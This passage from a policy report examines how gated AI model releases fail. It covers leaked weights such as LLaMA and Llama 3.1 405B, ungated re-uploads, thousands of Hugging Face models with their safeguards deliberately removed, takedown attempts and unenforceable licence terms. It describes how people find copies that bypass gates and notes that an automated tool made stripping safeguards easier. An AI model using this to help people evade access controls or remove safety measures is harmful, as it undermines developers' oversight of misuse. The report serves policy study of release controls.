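The leaked file was compressed, which might have limited what people could do with it, but a user in the discussion *Might consider attribution* noted that others had converted it back to a format suitable for further training. Mensch jokingly commented that the poster might consider giving credit, and did not demand that Hugging Face remove the model. VentureBeat mentions no misuse. One annoyed commenter raised a safety concern, saying that Mistral had not released this early model to the public and that it could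 have serious undiscovered flaws.

#### Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024

The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, reportedly appeared on 4chan on 22 July 2024, about a day before the 23 July release date given on Meta's *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024) page. Creative Collaboration's *The first GPT-4-class AI model anyone can download has arrived* (2024) suggests why people were impatient for it.

The Llama 3.1 405B weights seem to have leaked through a mistake on Hugging Face. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* describes an allegedly accidental leak of almost 820 gigabytes through a page there. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* gives the size as 763.84 gigabytes and adds that the page soon disappeared, its owner apparently having failed to make it private in time. The two sizes agree if NewBeeNLP used the slightly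 larger gigabytes that many computers display. Neither newsletter establishes who owned the page, so it is unclear whether an approved recipient was responsible. Neither reports any misuse before the official release.

If Meta's own error caused the leak, the number of approved recipients did not contribute to it, because a developer can leak a model before approving anyone.

### A gate that seems to have held

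Meta had used a similar gate for OPT, a family of language models it released in May 2022, nine months before LLaMA. According to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the company offered the smaller versions openly and the largest, with 175 billion weights, on request. The gate appears to have worked, as no leak of OPT-175B became widely known.

Meta (2022) reported that it gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an email address that matched a university or industry laboratory, and explained at length what they would do with the model. Staff manually checked each request for consistency and accuracy before sending a download link. By 26 July, Meta had received more than 4,500 requests and approved 668 organisations and other applicants in 49 countries, or about 15% of the requests.

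Luck could explain the absence of a leak, even if screening had no effect. If each of the 668 recipients had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of no leak would be 51%. At 0.45% per recipient, it would still be 5%. The OPT-175B release is therefore reasonable evidence against leak probabilities much higher than 0.45%, but it gives little indication of whether the true figure was one in 300 or one in 30,000. These calculations also treat each recipient as a single person, although some were universities.

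OPT-175B was probably also less attractive to leak. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 350 gigabytes, far more than fits on one processor. LLaMA 13B, which has 13 billion weights, could run on a single processor that cost a few dollars an hour to rent, and Meta reported that it beat GPT-3, which is about the size of OPT-175B, on many tests. LLaMA attracted more than 100,000 requests in its first five months, compared with OPT-175B's 4,500 in under three.

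If Meta had approved 1,000 people for LLaMA on the first day, an average wait of seven days for the first leak would imply that each person had about a 1 in 7,000 chance of leaking the weights per day, 14 times the illustrative rate used earlier. The number of recipients is invented, and one leak is far too little evidence for an estimate, but it would not be surprising if people were many times more eager to leak a model that so many others wanted and could run at home.

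### Leaks and successes that nobody reports

Five leaks and one apparent success don't show that gates usually fail, because leaks are more likely to be reported than successes. Journalists write about a famous model appearing on 4chan, but not about a protein model that 80 laboratories received and kept to themselves. Five leaks would mean a failure rate of 50% if there were ten comparable gated releases in these years, but only 1% if there were 500.

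A recipient can also give the weights to a friend, sell them or lose them to a hacker without any torrent or news report appearing. OPT-175B may have leaked this way many times. A private copy is as useful to a determined misuser as a public one, and a spy agency that obtained a model from an approved laboratory would have good reason not to post it online. The record of public leaks could therefore overstate how often a gate fails completely and understate how often the most dangerous people get through.

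Solving this would require a list of models whose developers had reviewed applicants, chosen without regard to whether the weights later leaked, rather than more examples of leaks. A researcher would then search for public copies of each model and record how many recipients it had and how long its gate lasted, which would allow a rough estimate of r. The estimate would be a lower bound because the search would miss private leaks.

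### What the delays were worth

In each of the five cases, the gate kept the weights from the general public for some time.

| Model | Start of restricted access | Public leak | Official wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10 August 2022 | By 17 August 2022 | 22 August 2022 |
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 3 March 2023 | Llama 2, a successor, on 18 July 2023 |
| SDXL 0.9 | Late June 2023 | Before 18 July 2023 | SDXL 1.0, the finished version, on 26 July 2023 |
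| miqu | September 2023 or later | About 28 January 2024 | None announced at the time |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Unknown | 22 July 2024 | 23 July 2024 |

LLaMA's gate delayed public access by a week, and there is no sign that anyone used that time to make the model safer. Most people faced bigger obstacles than the gate. Biderman expected computing power to be the biggest constraint, and The Verge compared the raw model to an unfurnished apartment block. Even people who could run it were disappointed at first. Presser recalled that for several days the consensus on Twitter was that LLaMA was bad, until people found that the default settings in Meta's code were making the model repeat itself. A lack of know-how therefore held some users back for another two or three days after the leak.

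That obstacle disappeared once somebody published better settings. Meta's larger loss was the ability to decide who should have the model.

The Stable Diffusion and SDXL leaks took away the developer's chance to change its mind about publishing the weights, which is the main benefit of a staged release. After 17 August 2022, Stability AI could no longer have kept Stable Diffusion private. It went ahead with the public release anyway, so the leak gave people making celebrity pornography access only about five days earlier than they would otherwise have had it.

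Mistral may have benefited more commercially from its delay than the others, since by the time miqu leaked the company regarded it as an old model. But the people who downloaded miqu still considered it one of the best models they could get, so its age would not have made it much less useful to someone who wanted to misuse it.

The leak of Llama 3.1 405B mattered least because it came only a day before the official release. Downloading the 820 gigabytes would have taken about 18 hours of that day on a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

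## Ungated copies of gated models and attempts to remove them

Most ungated copies exist because the developer's licence allows anyone who gets through the gate to pass the weights on, not because the weights leaked. For example, the licence on the gated page for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* gives recipients the right to "use, reproduce, distribute, copy, create derivative works of, and make modifications to" the model.

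Redistributors must include a copy of the licence, keep a one-line copyright notice with the files, and display "Built with Llama" on a related page. They must also obey trade laws and follow Meta's use policy. Meta doesn't require them to set up a gate, record who downloads their copy, or refuse anyone.

Meta could have added a condition that copies must stay behind an equivalent gate. It had sent takedown notices after the first LLaMA leaked, so it knew how quickly weights spread. By the time of Llama 3.1, it seems to have cared more about its terms reaching every user than about who the users were. The agreement takes effect when a person accepts it or gains access to the model, so Meta expects people who download an ungated copy to follow the same terms, even if they never filled in the form.

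### Copies of Llama 3.1 8B

The simplest kind of copy is an exact re-upload. Nous Research, an AI company, has posted the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta trained to follow instructions. Its *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* page includes Meta's licence file but has no registration form. Positron AI's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* page also includes the licence, along with the use policy and a hash for each weights file. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file's contents, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. Anyone who knows the hashes of Meta's own files can therefore check that a stranger's copy is genuine, which removes one reason to download the model from Meta.

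The model takes up about 16 gigabytes at the precision most people download, so someone with an ordinary computer may prefer a compressed version. TensorBlock's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-GGUF* page offers several smaller files, including a 6.6-gigabyte one that TensorBlock describes as having extremely low quality loss. A user can download it with a single command. This page is also ungated, although it still names Meta's model as the original.

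Fine-tuned versions can lose the licence as well. MLShare (2024) posted one, *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*, on 8 August 2024, 16 days after Meta released the model, and labelled it Apache 2.0. LucasInsight put the same label on a version for English and Chinese, also called *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*. Both labels are probably wrong, because Meta lets people own the changes they make but requires them to pass on its agreement with any derivative. Someone who trusts the label will believe the model has no use policy, so Meta has lost control of both who gets the model and what they think they have agreed to.

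Hugging Face hosts all these copies alongside the gated original. A gate there is a setting on a single page, so it doesn't carry over when someone copies the files to another page. Hugging Face could often identify which copies came from a gated model. For example, the uploader of *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, another compressed version, entered Meta's gated page in the base model field. Hugging Face could use this field to apply the original's gate to every declared derivative, but it evidently doesn't. It has little reason to, since Meta permits redistribution of the model and hasn't asked for a gate on the copies.

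People also modify and re-upload the ungated copies. The best-known ungated copies come from Unsloth, a company that makes software for fine-tuning. When Unsloth's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* page was a few months old, Hugging Face listed 182 fine-tuned versions of it, 34 compressed ones, 13 merges, and 36 adapters (small add-on files that change how a model behaves). The people who made these 265 derivatives could have done so without contacting Meta. One re-upload, rombodawg's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-reuploaded*, appears, from its labels, to be an unmodified copy of Unsloth's copy.

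### How people find the copies

Someone whom Meta refuses doesn't need special knowledge to get an ungated copy, because other users can point them to one. On Hugging Face's forum, a user named Ricardo asked how to appeal after Meta refused a request for Llama 2. Someone replied that Meta rejects people who live in the European Union and suggested Unsloth's ungated models, saying their content is "basically the same".

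The same advice appears in *Hugging Face Gated Community*, a thread about a refusal for Llama 3.2. The explanation about the European Union did not fit there, since one participant wrote from Singapore and another reported an instant rejection in the United States. Unsloth's copies would have worked for all of them. The person recommending the copies had used them from the beginning because getting permission was too much trouble, not because of a refusal. For people like this, the gate is an inconvenience they avoid by downloading from a different page.

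Unsloth's motives appear to be commercial and harmless. Its page advertises software that fine-tunes Llama two to five times faster, and ready-made copies make the software easier to try. In 2026, Unsloth listed versions of every main Llama generation from 2 to 4, along with Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Someone who wants to misuse one of these gated models can therefore get it from a legitimate company that openly does what Meta's licence allows.

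### How many people download the copies

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how many people get gated models through ungated copies, but download figures for individual copies give some idea. Hugging Face recorded 72,688 downloads of Unsloth's copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in one month. That figure dates from late September 2024 or later, because the page already advertised support for Llama 3.2. Other copies of Llama 3.1 8B get far fewer downloads. Positron AI's had 421 in a month and TensorBlock's had 61. A few popular copies probably account for most downloads, while dozens of unpopular ones serve as backups.

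The best comparison between a gated original and a copy comes from Longpre and colleagues, who ranked the models created between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. A compressed version of Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in its family, came sixth with 1.0%. Meta released the original in September 2024, so it was also eligible, but it did not make the top ten, where the lowest share was 0.8%. The compressed version therefore seems to have had more downloads than the original. Avoiding the gate may not have been the reason, since the compressed file is smaller and some apps probably download it automatically. Longpre and colleagues also don't say whether the compressed version was itself gated.

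The same ranking shows how important repackaging has become. The community account for LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, had 16.4% of downloads. Comfy, which repackages models for image-making software, had 5.4%, and MLX Community, which converts them for Apple computers, had 2.6%. The earlier figure of over 22% refers to these three groups.

The 22% figure shows that many people routinely get models from someone other than the developer. It doesn't measure how many downloads bypassed a gate, because much of what these groups repackage, such as the models of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, was never gated. Compressed models also rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025 in the sample that Longpre and colleagues examined by hand. A gate on the developer's page matters less as more people get used to getting models elsewhere.

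To count ungated copies, a researcher could list the gated models on Hugging Face, use the base-model field to find their derivatives, check which of those are gated, and add up the monthly downloads of gated and ungated models separately. The count would still be too low, because some uploaders leave the field blank and it would miss copies on other sites.

### Copies without safeguards

Some derivatives are more worrying than a compressed Llama because someone has deliberately removed their safeguards. The AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for such models. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and reports 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets meant for removing safeguards. On average, other people had compressed and re-posted each original 2.4 times.

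Gates have not kept gated models out of this collection. About 57% of the modified models were based on models from Western developers, and Llama accounted for 52% of those Western-derived models whose base 10a Labs could identify, or roughly 30% of the whole collection. Qwen, which Alibaba generally offers without a gate, also accounts for about 30%. If Meta's gate had seriously hindered people who remove safeguards, Llama might have been much rarer than Qwen. The comparison is rough because Llama was more established for much of the period, and its popularity could be hiding some effect of the gate.

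In the 22 months before November 2025, people published about 89 new models without safeguards each month. An automated tool then made removing safeguards much easier, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. Most of the more than 1,000 people and groups who published these models published only one.

These figures are approximate because 10a Labs found its candidates mainly through keywords and had a language model, GPT-5, sort them with no human check. Other researchers have reached similar totals with different methods. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models without safeguards among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, and 10a Labs cites a third study that profiled 8,608. About ten thousand is a reasonable estimate of the number of pages, but the studies define these models differently, so differences between their totals do not measure growth.

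Downloads are also very uneven. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 per model, which implies about 179 million in total, but the tenth most downloaded model alone had 2.6 million. Some of these downloads were presumably automatic, and plenty of people want a model without safeguards for fiction or for testing computer security. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models and classified 411 of them (25%) as openly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or for generating malware. An application on GitHub may have no users, so this is better evidence of intent than of harm.

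### What a host can delete

Hugging Face can delete any ungated copy on its site, but it has to find the copy first. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that the site had 2,669,509 public model pages on 28 February 2026, about 800,000 more than Longpre and colleagues counted the previous summer. That is far too many for staff to inspect by hand.

Exact re-uploads are the easiest to catch, because the site could keep a list of hashes for files it has removed and block any new upload that matches. But converting or compressing a model changes every hash, so none of the 8,164 compressed copies in the 10a Labs census would match its original. Searching names and descriptions for suspicious words would find many of these copies, but when 10a Labs did this, 30% of its results were false positives.

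Hugging Face may leave a model online even after identifying it as lacking safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that the site had flagged only 16.5% of such models in the paper's sample as breaking the content policy, and had marked their pages as not suitable for all audiences. The label may warn a teenager or an unsuspecting user, but someone who wants to misuse a model can treat it as a recommendation.

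Removing the original after others have copied it achieves little, according to 10a Labs. Many copies are also on other sites. Deleting a page on Hugging Face does not affect Ollama, a program with its own library of downloadable models. Of the 1,643 applications, 43% mentioned Ollama and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

Deleting the copies is more promising, because three accounts posted 52% of the compressed ones. One of the three, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face along with all its models after 10a Labs had collected its data. It is unclear whether the site or the owner deleted the account, but its disappearance removed 936 compressed copies at once, or 11% of the total.

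10a Labs says these models persist as copies elsewhere, but it doesn't report how many of the 936 it could still find. Some probably became harder to get. Replacing them would be fairly easy as long as the originals remained online, since another of the three accounts, mradermacher, accepts public requests and has had about 3,000 discussions with users. To make a removal last, the host would have to delete the original and the copies at about the same time, then keep watching for new copies. It would also have to accept losing some ordinary models, which make up most of the more than 26,000 on the third account, RichardErkhov. Only 364 of that account's compressed copies were in the census.

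### What a copyright notice can reach

A developer can ask a host to remove a copy by claiming that it infringes the developer's rights. This works best when the licence forbids redistribution, as Meta argued about the first LLaMA. The Llama 3.1 licence allows redistribution on certain conditions, so Meta would have a weaker case against a copy that meets them. Meta could still object to a mislabelled copy, because it may end the agreement with anyone who breaks the terms, who must then delete the model. But the uploader could probably satisfy Meta by correcting the label and adding the licence, and the model would then be as easy to download as before.

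Hosts may also hesitate when they can't tell who owns a model. Hugging Face received a request to take down Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the page of Runway, one of the companies that developed Stable Diffusion. In *Report : Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face answered that it didn't know what agreements existed between Runway and Stability AI. It marked the page as having disputed rights, reserved the option of disabling it later, and waited for a formal legal request.

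A takedown notice also works only if it reaches someone who has the file and is willing to respond. Hugging Face and GitHub are companies that developers can contact and that have lawyers to handle notices, but torrents have no equivalent recipient. Developers also can't see copies on people's hard drives.

### GPT-4chan, 2022

GPT-4chan was an early test of how quickly a host could remove a model. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made the model by fine-tuning an existing language model on posts from a 4chan board known for racist and other hateful content. On 3 June 2022 Kilcher released a video about it and put the weights on Hugging Face. According to The Gradient (2022), Kilcher's bots had already written more than 30,000 posts on the board.

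Hugging Face responded to criticism by gating the model. Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, but the gating feature was not ready then, and Hugging Face had to finish it in a hurry. Soon afterwards it disabled downloads altogether. By that time people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted links to other copies on Twitter, Reddit and elsewhere. Kilcher is listed as the creator of one copy, *GPT-4chan Model* (Kilcher, 2022), which the Internet Archive dates to 7 June, four days after the video.

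In *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher then asked whether the remaining Hugging Face page could link to another download source. Staff said no, because that would defeat the purpose of limiting access. Kilcher pointed out that the page already linked to a project website, which might explain how to get the model, and listed checksums (hashes) for people who downloaded it by torrent. Hugging Face could not remove the copies hosted elsewhere, only stop advertising them.

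The formula for leaks also applies to re-uploads, with N as the number of people who have a copy and p as each one's chance of re-posting it after the host deletes the original. With 1,400 people, a p of about 1 in 2,000 is enough for an even chance of a re-upload. At 1 in 1,000, the chance is 75%, and at 1 in 200 it is 99.9%. Some of the 1,400 downloads were probably repeats, which makes N smaller, but a model that attracts this much attention will have some fans who are unusually motivated to re-post it. A host that acts within minutes, while N is still 10 or 20, has a much better chance of preventing a re-upload.

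Deleting a file also doesn't stop someone from making a similar model. A user called v2ray later trained *GPT4chan-8B*, an eight-billion-parameter model, on 4chan data and published it on Hugging Face itself, with a permissive licence and no gate.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024

In August 2024 Runway took down its own page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was then almost two years old. The date comes from *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, in which muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned other users to switch to an alternative. Runway's reasons are unclear.

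Several people had saved the files. Around the time of the removal, hyliu posted a 15.2-gigabyte archive of them as *sd1.5backup*. A community account put up a mirror under almost the same name as Runway's page, and flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* copies that mirror, including its notice that it is a mirror. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page offers the file that Runway had published, with the same hash, and a lower-precision version. Comfy-Org said it was preserving an outdated model for technical reasons, such as testing.

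These copies became very popular. In the ranking by Longpre and colleagues, the mirror had 2.4% of downloads and the Comfy-Org archive had 1.1%. Together they had more downloads than DeepSeek-R1, the year's most downloaded new model, which had 2.8%. Many of the downloads probably came from software that fetches the model automatically, but that software had evidently switched to the copies. Hugging Face stated on the Comfy-Org archive's public page that it did not track the archive's downloads, so outsiders could easily have missed how popular the copies were, but Longpre and colleagues had access to internal records.

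The removal confused some people. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, could not find the licence agreement to accept and asked Hugging Face to reset their access. Another user explained that the page no longer existed and named the mirror. One forum question solved the problem, though someone who wanted the model for something shameful might have been less willing to ask.

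### Civitai's models of real people, 2025

Civitai's removal of models of real people is the largest of these cases and the most directly linked to harm. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. Most of the models depicted women, either celebrities or lesser-known internet personalities, and users had been making sexual images of these women without their consent. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of the models, according to researchers at the University of Zurich.

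Users had started saving the models before the ban. Civitai had signalled a policy change earlier in May and gave the original uploaders a short time before deleting their models. A group with hundreds of members organised the effort on Discord and shared a program that could move models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. By July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had identified more than 5,000 re-uploads.

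That is about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted. The true share still available must be higher, since the reporter counted only copies on Hugging Face and the group was still adding more. Even so, many of the other models may have become unavailable to the public, particularly models of less famous people that nobody in the group thought to save. The removal may have made a real difference to women depicted by those models.

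The re-uploads were also much harder to find. Their pages had names such as "Test model", and searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not bring them up. Users had to know about a separate website, made by the same group, that matched each deleted model to its new location. With the site, they could find a model almost as easily as before.

Hugging Face could have found the disguised models the same way the reporter did, by using the Zurich researchers' spreadsheet, which had the hash of every deleted model. But it did not respond to 404 Media, and its content policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people. Many re-uploads therefore stayed online because Hugging Face had not decided to remove them, although it could have.

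### Torrents and private copies

Pirate Face, a website operating in 2026, creates torrents of models on Hugging Face and promises that nobody can ever take them down. Its page *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises more than 669,000 eligible models and gives each file's official hash, so users can check what they receive from strangers.

Pirate Face promises more than its current network can guarantee. A torrent works only while at least one person with a complete copy, called a seeder, is online. The popular models on Pirate Face's front page had nine seeders at most, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765-gigabyte model, had one. For now this hardly matters, because the torrents also download from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face deleted the model, downloads would depend on that one seeder's computer. If seeders were each online half the time, independently of one another, one seeder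 would keep a model available 50% of the time and seven would keep it available 99% of the time. A model that people feared losing would probably attract more seeders, as LLaMA did in 2023.

Pirate Face is also less of a threat to gates than its name suggests. Its list of trending models includes only those with a permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, and the original Llama models have neither. However, if the site relies on uploaders' licence labels, it might accept a fine-tuned Llama wrongly labelled Apache 2.0. The site also uses Llama 4 as the example for a planned download feature, so it may not intend to keep gated models out.

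People can use private copies without a network connection, so removing online copies can affect only people who don't yet have the model or who have deleted it and want it back.

### Does removal stop casual misusers?

Bengio and colleagues cite only the Hugging Face page for GPT-4chan to support their view that removal is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. The page is good evidence that a host can disable a model, but it doesn't show how many people then gave up looking for it. That number is uncertain, given the 1,400 earlier downloads and the links on social media. Their claim is best read as careful expert judgement that is not based on a measurement.

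The judgement is still plausible, and the Civitai case supports it better than GPT-4chan does. The reporter found re-uploads of fewer than half of the deleted models, and these no longer came up in an ordinary search, so a person acting on a whim might well have given up. The second half of the judgement, that motivated people can still get copies, has much stronger support, since copies survived in all three cases.

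Removing a model's page seems to hinder casual misusers only if the remaining copies are hard to find. It did not hinder them with Stable Diffusion 1.5, because a mirror was on the same site under nearly the same name, and any search for the model would have led to it. This suggests that gates do little to hinder casual misusers of Llama, since ungated copies are very easy to find. The copies have the model's name in their titles, a reputable company maintains some of them, and strangers recommend them to people whom Meta has refused. Nobody is trying to remove them, because the licence permits them.

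The weekly download records that Longpre and colleagues compiled could provide a better test. A researcher could add up the downloads of every known copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the months before and after August 2024. If the total fell sharply and stayed low, the removal would have deterred many people, although the records could not show whether any of them were misusers. If it recovered within a week or two, the removal was a small barrier for users in general. Automatic downloads would complicate the result, because a program that requests a deleted page will fail until somebody updates it, while a person can look for another copy the same day.

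## Terms of use and access fees

Meta considers people bound by its Llama terms even if they download an ungated copy without filling out its form. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* likewise cover its older Gemma models "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". In principle, terms could therefore restrain people who obtain a model without registering, but only if someone enforces them.

### From a promise to a penalty

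A developer that relies on terms of use needs downloaders to promise not to use the model for certain purposes. It must then find out when someone breaks that promise, and end their licence or sue them. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), the courts of California hear any dispute.

A promise to follow the terms of use is easy to get but does little to stop people who intend harm. Much of what Meta forbids, such as fraud and child exploitation, is already a crime. A person willing to risk prison is unlikely to worry about breaking an agreement, particularly one they accepted under a false name.

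Meta can't see what people do with a downloaded Llama model, so it provides an email address where anyone can report violations of its terms. But someone who receives a phishing email has no way of knowing that Llama wrote it. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) treats the difficulty of detecting violations as a general problem for licences that restrict how people use a model.

Even if the developer learns of a violation, to enforce the licence it must identify the violator and find a court with jurisdiction over them. Ending the licence doesn't stop the file from working. Google reserves the right to restrict use of Gemma "remotely or otherwise", but it can't restrict a copy on a computer with no network connection.

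These difficulties multiply. If a developer heard about 10% of violations, identified the person in half of those cases, and got a penalty imposed on a fifth of the people it identified, only 1% of violations would lead to a penalty. A gate that collects real names might help the developer identify more violators, but it does not help it hear about more violations.

### What the licences forbid

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits a long list of uses, including crimes but also some lawful work, such as military uses, the nuclear industry and the operation of critical infrastructure. In its FAQ, Meta gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage the City of Burlington's grid. The policy prohibits this unless Meta grants an exception, which it considers case by case, but an electric company that asks for one is unlikely to misuse the model.

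By the time it released Llama 4, Meta had also banned people from intentionally removing safety measures. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* had no such rule, so removing Llama 3's safeguards did not in itself break that policy.

Google's list for the older Gemma models, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, is more general. It covers dangerous, illegal or malicious activities and content that violates other people's rights. Google is more demanding about sharing the models. Anyone who shares one must make Google's restrictions an enforceable part of their own agreement with the recipient. Google also counts a separate model as a derivative if someone trained it on Gemma's outputs to make it perform similarly.

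Other developers use Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), which give broad permission to use and share a model but forbid a list of purposes. Stable Diffusion helped make them popular. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) compares 77 clauses from seven licences of this general kind, including Llama 2's. Almost all the licences have clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Nearly all the clauses prohibit a use outright instead of allowing it under certain conditions.

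| Licence | Limits on purpose | What people must do when they share the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Long list, including military use, weapons, malware and fraud | Include the licence, which requires compliance with the use policy |
| Gemma before version 4 | Illegal, dangerous or malicious activities, and violations of rights | Include the terms and make the restrictions enforceable |
| RAIL licences | Vary, but usually cover discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law | Usually pass on the restrictions |
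| Apache 2.0 | None | Include the licence and keep notices |

Apache 2.0, the licence of Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, does not restrict what the models are used for. Building a military chatbot on Muse Glimmer would therefore not break its licence, although building one on the older Llama 4 would break that model's terms.

### ChatBIT

In November 2024, the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a prominent case of people ignoring Meta's terms. Six people, including researchers at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army, had built a chatbot called ChatBIT. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on 100,000 records of military dialogue.

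The researchers wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions for people making operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. They did not disclose whether it had entered service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities.

The researchers' evidence of ChatBIT's quality is modest. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, explains that they compared it with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot derived from Llama. ChatBIT did better on BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of how closely a model's text matches a reference text. It also answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory more fully and accurately, as one would expect of a model trained on military dialogue.

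#### Meta's reply

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the project had achieved much, because 100,000 records is very few compared with the trillions of tokens (pieces of text) used to train most such models. That comparison is misleading because Meta had already done the expensive training, on about a trillion tokens according to Cheung, and fine-tuning needs far less data. Developers start from someone else's weights mainly to benefit from that earlier training.

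In Pakistan Today's version of the Reuters story, a Meta spokesperson also called the role of one "outdated" model "irrelevant" given China's own investment in AI. Within days of the report, Meta was letting US military contractors use Llama for similar purposes (Fortune, 2024), so its objection by then was to which country's military was using the model.

#### How the researchers got the weights

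Reuters identifies the model as Llama 2 13B and dates its release to February 2023, but Llama 2 came out in July 2023. Cheung also mentions Llama 2 but links the model to Meta's February 2023 paper, and The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* names it as Llama-13B. The researchers therefore most likely used the first LLaMA, which Meta offered only to approved researchers but which leaked a week later.

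The accounts of ChatBIT do not establish how its developers obtained LLaMA. Meta may have approved one of them, since the team included people from Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University, but they may equally have used the torrent or a re-upload. ChatBIT is therefore weak evidence that Meta's application process approved the wrong people. The military ban that Reuters quoted also uses the wording of Meta's later policies, whereas the first LLaMA had its own research licence.

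Cheung also describes projects that used Llama 2, which are better evidence about registration gates because anyone could request that model through a form. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a large defence company, used it to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. This raised the score for their jamming strategies by about 25 to 31% in a simulation, which is still far from a working weapon. Researchers at an institute of Norinco, an arms maker under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces. The gate did not keep these researchers from the model, whether they filled in Meta's form or found a copy elsewhere.

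#### What Meta could do about it

ChatBIT is an unusually favourable case for enforcement, because the researchers published their work under their own names, so Meta did not have to detect the use or identify the users. Even so, Meta announced no lawsuit in the replies that Reuters printed. It is hard to see what a lawsuit would have achieved, since a Californian court could not make a Chinese military institute obey an order to delete a file.

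Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the case in arguing that access to the weights is a more pressing concern than what a licence forbids. That seems right for foreign militaries. Published projects are probably only some of the military uses of Llama, since Meta cannot object to a project that is kept secret.

The case doesn't establish that Llama gave China's military an important advantage. The researchers might have built something just as good on another model.

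### Terms that disappear downstream

Many people who use a model in their own software lose track of its terms. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often this happens. They collected records of 1,627,519 models and 364,917 datasets on Hugging Face up to April 2025, then searched GitHub for Python programs that named any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes.

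A program may mention a model without using it, so the researchers checked the code for any of 11,000 patterns that indicate it runs a model. This left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models. The researchers then used an automated tool to identify each project's licences and a set of rules to determine whether they were compatible with the model's licence.

Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5%) broke the model's licence according to these rules. Licences written for machine learning, which often restrict how people may use a model, were carried over least often. Only 0.4% of links from models with these licences led to a project with the same kind of licence, compared with 6.7% for non-commercial licences. In 84.9% of the violations, a project under a permissive licence used a model under a machine-learning licence.

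The 35.5% violation rate depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's compatibility table to the links, the rate was 3.2%. Their own table also covers machine-learning licences, which commonly require applications to include the model's original terms. But a program can use a model without containing it, and many of these programs probably download the weights from Hugging Face when run. The user can then still find the model's licence there and may have to pass its gate. A programmer who puts a permissive licence on such a program may intend it to cover only their own code.

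Jewitt and colleagues think a cautious lawyer would find more violations than they did. They estimate that choosing a different licence would fix 86.4% of the violations, which suggests most are careless rather than deliberate.

There is similar evidence for derivatives, where people do pass on the weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, finds that when a derivative's licence differs from its parent's, the change tends to be from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. In the paper's ranking of licences by how early they appear in chains of derivatives, seven of the first eight are Llama, Gemma or RAIL licences. The mislabelled copies of Llama 3.1 are therefore part of a wider pattern.

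This loss probably makes little difference to people determined to misuse a model, who would ignore the terms anyway. It matters more for ordinary programmers and companies, who might have obeyed a rule if they had known about it.

### Excluding Europeans

Some of Meta's terms depend on where the user is based. In the use policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, Meta withholds rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there.

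The exclusion does not cover all use in the EU. A start-up headquartered in Paris may not build on these models, but an American company may have its Paris staff do so and then sell the product to French customers. According to Meta, those employees may use the models for their work but not for personal projects if they are domiciled in the EU. A European company's American subsidiary may also use the models, as long as the European side takes no part in development or distribution.

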